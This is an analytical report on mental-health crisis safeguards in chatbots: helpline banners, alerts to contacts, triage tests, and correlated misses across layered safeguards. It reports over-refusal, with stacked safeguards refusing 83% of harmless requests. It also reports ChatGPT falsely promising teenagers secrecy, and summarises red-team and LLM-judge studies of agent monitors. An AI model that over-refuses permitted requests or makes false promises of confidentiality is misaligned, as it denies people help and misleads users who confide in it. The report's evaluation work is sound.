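The study is weak evidence for the size of these effects in current products, whose models are much stronger. The defences target deliberate misuse, not distress. Zhang and colleagues tested each defence alone, so the losses from combining several are unknown. A maker can still use the study's method by running harmless questions of the kind its advisor receives, such as a few hundred on medicines and tenancy law, with each safeguard on and off, and counting the correct answers lost.

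### Interruptions, silence and privacy

Refusal rates measure how often the system interrupts people, but not what they do afterwards. Someone who asks about grief and gets a crisis message may ignore it and continue, or may close the app.

At 99 per cent specificity, a person who sends 100 harmless messages a week sees one needless helpline banner a week on average. These false alarms probably concentrate among people who write about dark subjects, such as crime novelists and hospice nurses, who may see several a day. If one of them later needs the helpline, they will have learned to scroll past the banner. Nelson and colleagues name this danger, alert fatigue, but do not measure it. A maker could check for it by comparing how often people open the helpline details on their first banner and on their tenth. It could also limit repeat banners by showing only one per conversation unless the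 risk rises.

People may hide their distress if they expect the chatbot to react. A 29-year-old woman told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she kept from her therapist, her parents and her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). An alert to her family might have helped her, but she might have told the chatbot nothing if she had known it could send one. One death can't show which effect is more common, so a maker who adds alerts should check whether disclosures fall afterwards.

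A product that can send alerts about its users should explain in advance who might be told and when, and the model's rules should forbid promises of secrecy. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, quoted in Tech Times UK, says that ChatGPT tells teenagers it won't tell anybody about their conversations. That promise is false if the product can notify parents, and a teenager who finds out is unlikely to confide in it again.

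Scanning reduces privacy even when nothing is flagged, because software evaluates every message for signs of illness. Privacy is reduced further when a person reads the conversation. One former reviewer in the Pulitzer Center's account felt that she read people's diaries for a living. If staff reviewed every flag in the million-message example after one check, 9,995 of the 10,445 messages they opened would come from people who showed no risk. After both checks, the figure would be 200 of about 630. Higher precision therefore protects privacy as well as reducing workload. OpenAI seems to weigh privacy differently for different risks. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because ChatGPT conversations are private, though it would refer cases involving threats to others.

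Privacy also limits what a maker can learn about misses, because someone has to read conversations that the classifier didn't flag. In the example, about one unflagged message in 20,000 is a miss, so finding one takes a lot of reading. Stamatis and colleagues audited Ash only among users who had agreed to share their data for research, so they could not estimate how often the product missed risk among everyone else, who may write differently. A maker can reduce the reading by sampling most heavily just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, and taking a smaller random sample of the rest to find misses that the classifier scored near zero.

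## Acting on a detection and referring people to outside help

A classifier's flag protects people only if the application acts on it. The possible actions range from adding a line of text to the answer to calling the police, and they differ mainly in how much control they leave the user.

### Eight actions, from mild to severe

| Action | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline in the answer | The model mentions outside help as part of its reply | ChatGPT, Claude.ai, Ash |
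| Crisis banner | The application displays helpline details beside the conversation | ChatGPT, Claude.ai, Ash |
| Closer monitoring | The application checks the next few turns more strictly | Ash |
| Change of model | The application sends the message to a different model | ChatGPT, as of October 2025 |
| Blocked answer | The application withholds the draft | ChatGPT |
| Human review | Trained staff read the flagged conversation | ChatGPT |
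| Message to a parent or trusted contact | The company alerts someone close to the user | ChatGPT |
| Emergency services | The company passes information to the police or other responders | ChatGPT, mainly for threats to others |

Users decide what to do when the company shows them a helpline or banner, but if it alerts a relative or reports them to the police, it involves other people and can't take that back.

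By August 2025 OpenAI had trained ChatGPT's model to refer users in the United States to 988, users in Britain to Samaritans, and users in other countries to Find A Helpline, an international directory. By January 2026 ChatGPT also had a banner headed "Help is available".

Nix (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* that research found chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help. A banner that refers users to help can cover many of the cases where the chatbot doesn't.

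When the model does mention help, the wording matters. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) classifies each referral by whom it points to, whether it names a specific service, and whether its tone is urgent, recommending or merely inviting. Both "call 988 now" and "988 is always there if you need it" count as referrals. A maker that doesn't distinguish between them won't notice if its model shifts from the urgent wording to the casual one during a conversation.

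After a user discloses a suicidal thought, it makes sense to lower the classifier's threshold for a while, because a remark like "It doesn't matter anyway" means little by itself but much more two turns after such a disclosure. This closer monitoring has no effect that the user can see.

A system that detects distress can also switch the conversation to a different model. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), a router had been sending sensitive parts of conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. For users who hadn't chosen a reasoning model, OpenAI was switching to sending those parts to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model. Routing lets a developer focus its work on handling distress on one model. But the user may notice a sudden change of manner just after saying something difficult, and if the router misses the distress, the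 original model keeps responding.

### Claude.ai's banner

The banner lists helplines that people can phone, text or message online, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. Anthropic chooses them based on the user's location, using ThroughLine's directory, which covers more than 170 countries. Anthropic also offers a link to a safety plan, a short personal list of warning signs, ways to cope, people to contact and ways to make one's surroundings safer. The plan takes about five minutes to complete and is provided in nine languages by Koko, a non-profit. Neither the helplines nor Koko receives anything from the user's chats, and using or ignoring the banner doesn't affect the user's account.

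A maintained directory keeps helpline numbers current, but someone who is travelling, or whose connection passes through another country, could still see helplines they can't use. A banner should therefore let people change the country. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* provides a fuller checklist that scores an app out of 65 on seven dimensions, including how easy the help is to reach, whether it suits the user's location and language, and whether new users learn about it when they sign up.

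After showing a banner, Claude.ai doesn't show another for about two hours. The pause should reduce alert fatigue, but someone might dismiss the banner after an ambiguous remark, then describe a plan 90 minutes later. Anthropic mentions no exception for rising risk, so the user may then depend on the model alone.

### Why the conversation can continue

The helpline banner and the answer appear in separate parts of the screen, so showing the banner doesn't interrupt the answer. Someone who says they don't want a helpline can get a reply that asks what the past few weeks have been like, with a helpline underneath. Replacing that reply with a crisis message would deny them the conversation they came for.

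For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had used AI during a mental-health crisis. Respondents described turning to it because they had no access to professionals or were afraid of burdening others. They volunteered through a mental-health charity, so their accounts can't show how common these motives are. The researchers also interviewed 16 mental-health experts, who considered contact with other people essential in a crisis. The researchers conclude that a chatbot should make the user readier to take a positive step, such as calling a friend, while calming any intention to do harm. This supports using both a banner that gives a helpline number and a conversation that can make someone readier to use it.

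The model's reply can contradict a helpline banner if the model's input doesn't show that the banner is on the screen. For example, the model might agree not to bring up helplines in a reply that appears directly above the banner. To prevent this, the code can add a line to the input stating that the banner is visible.

When an answer is dangerous, the application has to block it, because adding a banner with a helpline number leaves the harmful instruction in place.

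### Trusted contacts and parents

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional alert for adults that works in four steps:

1. The user names one other adult in the settings, who has a week to accept.
2. If the automated system detects a possible serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
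3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. OpenAI aims to finish within an hour.
4. If the reviewers confirm the concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app. It explains that self-harm came up in a worrying way and suggests checking in, but includes nothing from the chat.

Warning the user first is a good choice because it avoids secret surveillance and gives the user something to do during the review. It also gives users who don't want their contact to know a chance to remove that contact. OpenAI doesn't explain whether removing the contact would stop an alert already under review.

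An hour is a long time to wait in a crisis, and human review can be much faster. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) describes the process at Koko, which ran a peer-support app in 2017. Koko's software responded automatically when a classifier was more than 95 per cent confident. Otherwise, three moderators judged the post, which took 77 seconds on average. However, they read only one short post, and the result was just some questions and a list of helplines. OpenAI's reviewers may have to read a long conversation before they alert someone's family.

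The alert also works only for people who have set it up. In September 2026, four months after the launch, OpenAI told NPR it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of the feature. When she asked about it in voice mode, where it wasn't available, ChatGPT suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI says ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone who types messages showing serious distress.

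That is late to ask for a contact. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. People with experience of suicidal thoughts said much the same in focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside. Whiteside tried the feature herself and found the steps simple, but thought they might be harder to follow when very upset. Jennifer Lockman, another psychologist, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden on others, which makes them less likely to name a contact. Fear of being a burden is also one reason people in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues had turned to AI. Asking for a contact at sign-up, as a doctor's surgery does, would reach some people at risk earlier.

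Parents whose accounts are linked to a teenager's can also receive alerts after human review, but they can't read the conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI added that it might give emergency responders the information they need to protect a teenager. For adults, OpenAI's April 2026 account of police referrals still covers only harm to others.

### Threats to other people

When a user threatens someone else, the person in danger may not know about it and so may be unable to call for help. OpenAI therefore takes further steps. Automated systems flag the conversation, and trained staff read it in context, including earlier behaviour on the account. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer it for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria.

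OpenAI can judge a risk imminent and credible enough to notify the police even if the user hasn't named a target, a weapon or a time. This flexibility is sensible because few people describe a plan in that much detail, but it leaves more to the reviewers' judgement and makes their decisions harder to check. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Users can appeal to have a ban lifted, but an appeal can't reverse the effects of a police visit.

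### The ChatGPT Health test

The best-known independent test of a crisis banner is part of a larger study of medical advice, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health from 9 to 11 January 2026, within days of its launch, and published the study in Nature Medicine that February.

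The team wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood results. Each of these 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, whether a friend had played down or exaggerated the problem, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made care hard to get. That produced 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, and three doctors had set the right answer. For half of the vignettes, only one level was correct:

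| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | 65% too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 7% wrong |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 77% | 23% wrong |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% not urgent enough |

The 52 per cent in the last row became the headline figure, but it comes from only two patients, one with an asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma patient accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health's responses mentioned this patient's rising carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it. None of a further 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas recommended too little urgency. The product seems to have recognised textbook emergencies and underestimated ones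 that look mild at first, but two patients are too few to show how often it missed emergencies in general.

In the other half of the vignettes, where two neighbouring levels were acceptable, 96 per cent of responses gave one of them. A friend's opinion raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3 to 13 per cent. Ramaswamy and colleagues stress that most shifts were towards less urgent care, but the majority was only 21 of 40. They found no significant effect of race or sex, although the test was too small to rule one out.

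One vignette described a 27-year-old who had had suicidal thoughts for weeks, had thought of a method and wanted help. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained no test results, but in none of 16 when the researchers added normal blood results, although these did not change the risk of suicide.

To see how far the problem went, the team added five more scenarios about suicidal thoughts, for a total of seven scenarios and 14 vignettes. The banner appeared for only four of the 14, and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten. It appeared for only one of the six vignettes in which the patient had thought of a method, and more reliably when the patient had not.

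The researchers describe this as unpredictable. It would be for a user, but it doesn't look random, because changing the patient's race, sex or circumstances made no difference in the 27-year-old's case. A classifier could behave like this if blood results made the message look more like a question about a laboratory report and pushed its score below the threshold. The study can't confirm that explanation, but it suggests a simple test for any maker, which is to add harmless material, such as test results or a work email, to messages that trigger the banner and see whether the banner still appears.

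The study doesn't give a miss rate for ordinary use. The 16 responses to each vignette are variants of one message, so the 224 responses are much weaker evidence than 224 different patients would be. The researchers also counted only banners, so their figures don't show how often the model mentioned 988 in its answer. In the 27-year-old's case, the model always recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, with or without blood results and even when the banner failed to appear. The doctors had judged that advice acceptable.

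### The dispute over the test's format

The researchers tested ChatGPT Health with exam-style prompts, unlike the messages real users write. They told it to choose a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, keep its explanation under 150 words, state its confidence and ask no questions. In March 2026 a team led by David Fraile Navarro at Macquarie University in Sydney argued that this format, not the models' ability, had caused the triage failures. The team has since run a larger experiment and softened the claim, adding "only" to the title of the revised paper, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026).

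The original argument relied on results such as those for an asthma case that the team had written. GPT-5.2 picked the emergency department in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the count rose from 0 to 25. Two Claude models got the case right every time in both formats.

For the larger experiment, the team ran the 60 original vignettes through six models in four formats:

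| Format | Acceptable advice, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording and exam instructions | 82% | 17% |
| Original wording, free answer | 81% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, free answer | 79% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, one letter | 84% | 21% |

The models scored worst in natural conversation, when they gave free answers to patients' wording, but many of these answers were reasonable. For the diabetic patient without test results, the models typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones at once, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The graders had to reduce this advice to one level of urgency and often chose "within 24 to 48 hours", which counted as a miss. About 60 per cent of all free answers also depended on something the patient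 had yet to check or report.

The doctor who audited the replication also doubted that the asthma patient needed the emergency department immediately. If that doctor is right, most of the 33 responses that the original study counted as errors were correct. The 52 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of what happens to real patients, but the replication doesn't show that those patients are safe either. Neither study let the patient answer questions, as patients normally do in triage.

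None of this affects the banner finding. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models through an API, not ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in Australia. The banner is a feature of the product, so they couldn't have observed it. The exam instructions also can't explain why one version of the message produced 16 banners and the other none, because the instructions were in both versions. They might have lowered the classifier's score in both, in which case banners would appear more often for people who write naturally. Testing that would require sending the 14 vignettes to ChatGPT Health in a patient's own words.

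### Whether a referral helps

A referral can fail at four points. The product may not show it, the user may not click on it, the click may not lead to contact with anyone, and the contact may not help. Companies mostly report on whether the product shows the referral.

Google has shown helpline numbers above the results of suicide-related searches for years. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* found no published data on whether this changes how many people use helplines, but Ajmani and colleagues call referrals from search engines largely ineffective at getting people to use helplines.

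Three randomised trials have tested ways to make such a prompt work better. Jaroszewski and colleagues studied 1,580 Koko users whose posts suggested a crisis. All saw a list of crisis services. Half were also asked how likely they were to use the list, and anyone who answered less than "very likely" could read short replies to common worries. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, tried a similar idea on the Dutch national helpline's website, with people who had severe suicidal thoughts but little intention of contacting the helpline. One group received a message tailored to their reason for not making contact, and the other received general advice. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources*, compared the 988 number alone with a one-minute exercise for social media users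 who might be in crisis.

| Trial | Outcome | Standard referral | Enhanced referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaroszewski and colleagues | Reported using a crisis service | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| Van der Burgt and colleagues | Clicked the link to the helpline | 35.7% | 33.1% |
| Cohen and colleagues | Reported using the resources provided | 38.6% | 78.0% |

Everyone in these trials got some kind of referral, so the results can show only whether extra effort improves on a plain banner, not whether a plain banner is better than no referral.

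Two of the trials found a gain, but both relied on self-reports. At Koko only 41 per cent answered the follow-up question, typically about 11 hours later. If none of the people who didn't answer had used a service, the rates would be 20.5 per cent with the enhanced version and 16.1 per cent without it, or one more person using a service for every 23 who got the enhanced version. Oddly, 41 per cent of the people who had told Koko they weren't in crisis later reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect some of them had been in crisis, but people may also have overstated their use of services. Robert Morris, a co-founder of Koko, was an author of both trials.

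The 78 per cent in the trial by Cohen and colleagues covers whatever resources the enhanced version provided, so it is not a rate of calls to 988. The trial also found a modest direct benefit, as hopelessness had fallen further ten minutes later among people who had done the exercise.

The Dutch trial recorded an action instead of relying on people's memory, and the tailored message made no significant difference to it. People who received the message rated themselves slightly more likely to contact the helpline later, but the helpline is anonymous, so we don't know whether they did.

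In the Dutch trial, about a third of those who finished clicked through to the page about contacting the helpline, or 20 to 24 per cent if everyone who dropped out counts as not clicking. Fewer than 10 per cent of people who take the website's usual self-test go on to that page. The difference may come from what both groups in the trial had in common. Both were asked why they were holding back, and both ended with a choice between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". Perhaps the question or the plain choice increased clicks more than the tailored text did. The participants had volunteered for a study, which may also explain the difference, but a maker could easily test a banner with a similar choice. A later Harvard University trial of messages like Koko's might have settled whether they work, but it stopped because too few people enrolled.

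A banner can briefly address several of the reasons people gave for holding back. Among the reluctant Koko users, 53 per cent just wanted to chat, 43 per cent didn't want anyone to call the police, and 31 per cent felt that their thoughts were too intense. In the Dutch trial, the most common reason was that people felt their problems weren't serious enough. The banner can offer text and online chat, and add that nobody has to be in immediate danger to get in touch. It should also give accurate information about police involvement. Koko told users that emergency visits follow fewer than 1 per cent of calls, which is reassuring without promising that they never happen.

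Even people who reach a helpline may not get lasting care. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, found only two randomised trials of crisis lines, so it is hard to tell how much of the relief callers report is due to the call. The review also describes a study of 654 callers referred to health care by an American crisis line. About two weeks later, 42 per cent had followed the referral, with rates of 60 per cent among those with health insurance and 36 per cent among those without. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of easily accessible services, gives a similar figure of 44 per cent from research by the same lead investigator, and lists cost among the main barriers. A banner cannot help with that cost, but a model that keeps talking can help someone look for a free clinic or work out what to say when they ring.

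A maker can track some of what happens after it shows a referral. The application can record how often people open or dismiss a banner, and a helpline can count arrivals from a link without learning anything about the chat. To compare two designs, the maker can assign users to them at random, as long as both designs include a helpline. It is much harder to find out whether people benefited, because someone has to ask them afterwards, and most of the Koko users never replied.

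## Measuring whether the safeguards miss the same cases

A second safeguard helps only with the cases that the first one misses. A maker may know that the model handles 95 per cent of risky conversations well and that the classifier catches 85 per cent. The maker still can't tell from these figures how many conversations get no protection, because both safeguards may miss the same ones.

### The joint miss rate

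The joint miss rate is the share of risky cases that every safeguard misses. For two safeguards, it can be calculated by multiplying their individual miss rates only if the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely. For example, if the model misses 5 per cent of risky cases and the classifier misses 15 per cent, the joint miss rate would be 0.75 per cent if their misses were independent.

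The correlation between the misses, written φ (the Greek letter phi), measures how far the safeguards are from independence. Give each safeguard a 1 for every case it misses and a 0 for every case it catches. Its average score is then its miss rate, p, and the standard deviation of its scores is √(p(1−p)). A correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, and the covariance here is just the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂. So:

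φ = (joint miss rate − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

Rearranging gives the figure a maker wants:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

With miss rates of 5 and 15 per cent, the square root is about 0.078. In 100,000 risky conversations, each 0.1 increase in correlation therefore adds about 778 that both safeguards miss.

| φ | Both miss | Share of the model's 5,000 misses that the classifier catches |
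|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 750 | 85% |
| 0.3 | 3,085 | 38% |
| 0.55 (fully coupled) | 5,000 | 0% |

In the last row, the classifier misses every case the model misses, plus another 10,000. φ can't exceed 0.55 here because the two miss rates differ so much. A correlation of 0.3 is more than half of that maximum, even though it sounds mild. A maker should therefore report the number of cases that both safeguards miss alongside φ.

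The classifier is still worth having at φ = 0.3, since it reduces the number of unprotected people from 5,000 to 3,085. But a maker who had multiplied the two safeguards' miss rates would have expected 750, underestimating the number of unprotected people by a factor of about four.

The formula is also useful for deciding where to focus effort. If the classifier team cuts its miss rate from 15 to 10 per cent and φ stays at 0.3, joint misses fall to about 2,460. If the team instead keeps the miss rate at 15 per cent and lowers φ to 0.1, they fall to about 1,530.

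To measure φ, a maker runs both safeguards on a set of conversations that clinicians have judged risky. It counts how often both catch the risk, only the model does, only the classifier does, or neither does. The conversations must not come from the safeguards' own flags, because the safeguard that flagged them would appear never to miss. The set must also be large. In 100 risky conversations, a maker would expect about three joint misses if φ is 0.3 and about one if the safeguards miss independently, a difference too small to rely on. In 2,000, it would expect about 62 and 15.

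### Why separately built safeguards fail together

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago when they tried to guard against bugs in critical systems. They had separate people write several versions of a program from the same specification, ran the versions side by side and used the majority's answer. The expected gains depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

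Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. In 1984 the researchers ran every version on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right results more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 of the tests, when independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

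The joint failures weren't confined to one university, so a shared teacher can't explain them. Four programmers made the same subtle mistake: they compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because a computer stores a limited number of digits. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that people make mistakes in the same places, even when they work alone, because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

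If two safeguards both find the same conversations harder, their misses will be correlated even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose 90 per cent of risky conversations are plainly worded, and each safeguard misses 2 per cent of those. The other 10 per cent are indirect, and each safeguard misses half. Within each group, the misses are independent. Each safeguard misses 6.8 per cent overall, so multiplying the two overall rates gives 462 joint misses in 100,000 risky conversations. The correct figure is 2,536, because both safeguards miss a quarter of the indirect conversations. The correlation between their misses is 0.33.

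Now suppose each safeguard struggles with a different 10 per cent:

| In 100,000 risky conversations | Each safeguard misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from multiplying | 6,800 | 462 |
| Both find the same 10% hard | 6,800 | 2,536 |
| Each finds a different 10% hard | 6,800 | 232 |

The result in the last row is better than independence would give. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that this is possible in theory when developers use different methods to build versions of a program. They extended work by Eckhardt and Lee, who had shown that independently developed versions still tend to fail together. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reached a similar result for hardware whose chance of failing varies with its surroundings. Separate development leaves it to chance whether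 the hard cases differ between versions, so engineers who want different failures have to require different methods. They can't tell from the theory how much a particular difference will help.

In a consumer advisor, the hard cases probably include indirect wording, private slang, and danger that becomes visible only over many messages. *NodeSyn* (2026) hints that models and classifiers have trouble with the same cases. In a test using self-harm questions that depend heavily on context, mainstream models often gave unsafe answers, but separate classifiers marked only 0.06 to 4.21 per cent of the exchanges as violations, depending on the classifier. The researchers suspect that the classifiers recognise explicit content and overlook nuance. If so, they are weakest where the models are also weakest. But the classifiers may also have been applying a looser definition of an unsafe answer, so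 the result is a reason to test for shared misses but doesn't show how common they are.

### Eighty conversations that Ash's classifier missed

The audit of Ash measured what one safeguard did in real conversations after another had failed, which is rarely done. Stamatis and colleagues drew 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. An LLM judge read each conversation four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If the judge flagged a conversation that Ash's separate classifier had not, two psychologists reviewed it, and a third settled any disagreement.

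| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Positive readings needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as risky | 45 | 35 |
| Ash's model had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 |

The team made the judge's test stricter in December because the September setting produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reviewing.

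The classifier missed 80 conversations that the psychologists confirmed as risky, and the chat model gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the very end. In another, Ash got the user to commit to contacting somebody but gave no helpline. In the third, the user later said the urge had passed. That user had received crisis resources a week earlier.

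This is good evidence that the second safeguard is valuable. A product that relied only on the classifier's banner would not have shown crisis resources in any of the 80 conversations. The classifier missed 15 per cent of the risky conversations that the judge found, even assuming that every conversation they both flagged was truly risky.

In the audit, the model failed in about 4 per cent of the cases where the classifier had failed. This is not evidence that the two safeguards fail independently, because we would also need to know how often the model failed where the classifier had succeeded. The psychologists did not review those 456 conversations.

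In the audit, the model gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 risky cases the classifier missed, a failure rate of 3.75 per cent. Whether the two safeguards' misses are independent also depends on how often the model fails in risky cases the classifier catches. Suppose there were 400 of those. If the model gave no crisis resources in 15, its failure rate would be 3.75 per cent in both groups, and the misses would be independent. If it failed in only two, its failure rate would be more than seven times as high where the classifier had also failed. The two safeguards would then share three misses, when fewer than one would be expected by chance.

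The way the team found the 80 conversations may also make the model look better than it is. The psychologists saw a conversation only if the judge flagged it. The judge is a language model, like Ash, so danger that is obvious to one is likely to be obvious to the other. If the danger was subtle enough that the classifier, the judge and the chat model all missed it, the team would not have counted the conversation.

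To check for this, psychologists read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing what the judge or the classifier had decided. They found six risky ones. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. That is reassuring, but six cases are too few to rule out a high miss rate. The team put the upper limit for complete failures at 0.5 per cent of all conversations. Only about 1 per cent of conversations were risky, so Ash could fail nearly half of the people at risk without exceeding that limit.

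Four of the six authors, including the lead author, work for Slingshot, which promotes Ash's safety as a reason to use it. The transcripts are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the review. To their credit, the authors published the three failures and a long list of limitations. A stronger audit would also have clinicians from outside the company review a random sample of the 456 conversations. This would supply the missing half of the calculation at little extra cost.

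### Written rules and language-model judges

Running every safeguard on the same labelled cases lets you calculate the correlation directly. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, did this for AI agents, which carry out actions such as running commands or changing files. Developers often have other software check each action before it runs. Yang compared five such checks on 1,119 actions, 560 of which they should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 rules that search the text of the action for dangerous patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges.

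| Pair | Missed alone | Both miss if independent | Both missed | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |

The rules alone did slightly worse than a single judge, but adding them to a judge worked far better than adding a second judge. The two judges' misses had a correlation of 0.43, while the correlation between the rules' misses and the judge's was close to zero.

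The last column is Yang's own measure. It gives the number of fully independent layers that would produce the joint miss rate actually observed, if each layer had the pair's average miss rate. The average is a geometric one, g = √(p₁p₂), and the formula is:

layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For the two judges this is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the two layers together give the protection of about 1.3 independent ones. Two layers score 2 if they fail independently. If their failures overlap as much as possible, they score 1 when they are equally accurate and somewhat more when they aren't. In the example with miss rates of 5 and 15 per cent, maximum overlap gives 1.22, and a correlation of 0.3 gives 1.42.

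The measure does not show how well the checks catch dangerous cases. Two independent checks that each miss half of those cases get a perfect score of 2, yet together they still let a quarter of them through.

A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it would add. Yang added a pack of rules to the rule layer, which cut that layer's miss rate by a fifth, but the pack caught nothing that a group of three judges would have let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86 per cent of dangerous actions by itself, yet it made nine extra catches in total across the four possible groups of three judges. By the same count, the judge left out of each group made 22 extra catches and the main rule layer made 86.

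In Yang's study, a check could send an action to a human reviewer instead of blocking it, and one judge did so for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. That judge missed 1.4 per cent of the dangerous actions if referrals count as catches and 9.8 per cent if they don't. Switching between these two counts reversed five of Yang's conclusions. Before measuring its safeguards, a maker also has to decide whether a casual mention of a helpline at the end of an answer counts as catching a person in crisis. The Ash audit counted crisis resources of any kind.

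The study found no correlation between the rules and the judges, but Yang notes that this doesn't show they are independent. The planned test for independence was inconclusive. The rules also had an advantage on two of the three collections of actions, because developers had tuned them on one and repaired them after failures on the other. On the third, which covers cloud services and other areas the rules weren't written for, they missed 53 per cent. On another team's dataset, where every check missed most of the dangerous cases, pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between independence and full coupling.

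There are further reasons to be cautious about applying the result to conversations. A rule can list the words that a command to delete a database must contain, but people can express despair without using any particular word. A keyword rule and a language model would therefore sometimes miss different messages. For example, Cerebral's filter missed "tired of being alive", which a language model would probably understand. Both would fail if they received only "Thanks for everything", without the messages before it. Yang's checks also judged each action separately, while the danger in a conversation can build up over an hour.

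I expect a keyword list and a chat model to fall somewhere between the two rows of the table, but nobody has published the measurement.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Correlated misses can have causes outside the safeguards. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a small open model with seven safeguards, including text filters, a separate classifier and a system prompt that urges the model to refuse. They tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests and recorded which requests succeeded against each safeguard.

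For the 15 pairs that didn't involve the classifier, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair was clearly above the baseline of 0.62, the average correlation between repeated runs of the same test on the model with no safeguards. Some requests nearly always got a harmful answer and others rarely did, so any two sets of results would have looked alike. The correlations alone are therefore not strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

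Alotaibi and Ahmed then adjusted for how often the bare model had failed on each request. The average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so the difficulty of the requests accounted for 71 per cent of the original correlation. But the share was 34 per cent for a more cautious model, and Yang's estimates for pairs of judges ranged from 32 to 62 per cent, depending on how the study measured difficulty.

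The reason two safeguards miss the same person makes no difference to that person, but it affects how the maker can fix the problem. If the safeguards share a design flaw, replacing either one could help. If both fail because some conversations are hard, a replacement will help only if it handles those conversations better.

The pairs that included the classifier had correlations of 0.11 or less. The classifier stopped nearly everything in this test, leaving hardly any misses to compare, so the low correlations don't show that it had different blind spots. The researchers also worded each request differently for each safeguard, so their figures show whether two safeguards fail on the same subjects, not on the same messages. A maker should run both safeguards and the bare model on identical conversations.

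The study's results on harmless requests may matter more to a consumer product. The researchers sent 100 of these through each safeguard separately, then through all seven together:

| | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| Bare model | 8% |
| Worst single safeguard (the system prompt) | 39% |
| At least one safeguard, tested separately | 60% |
| Prediction if refusals were independent | 81% |
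| All seven together | 83% |

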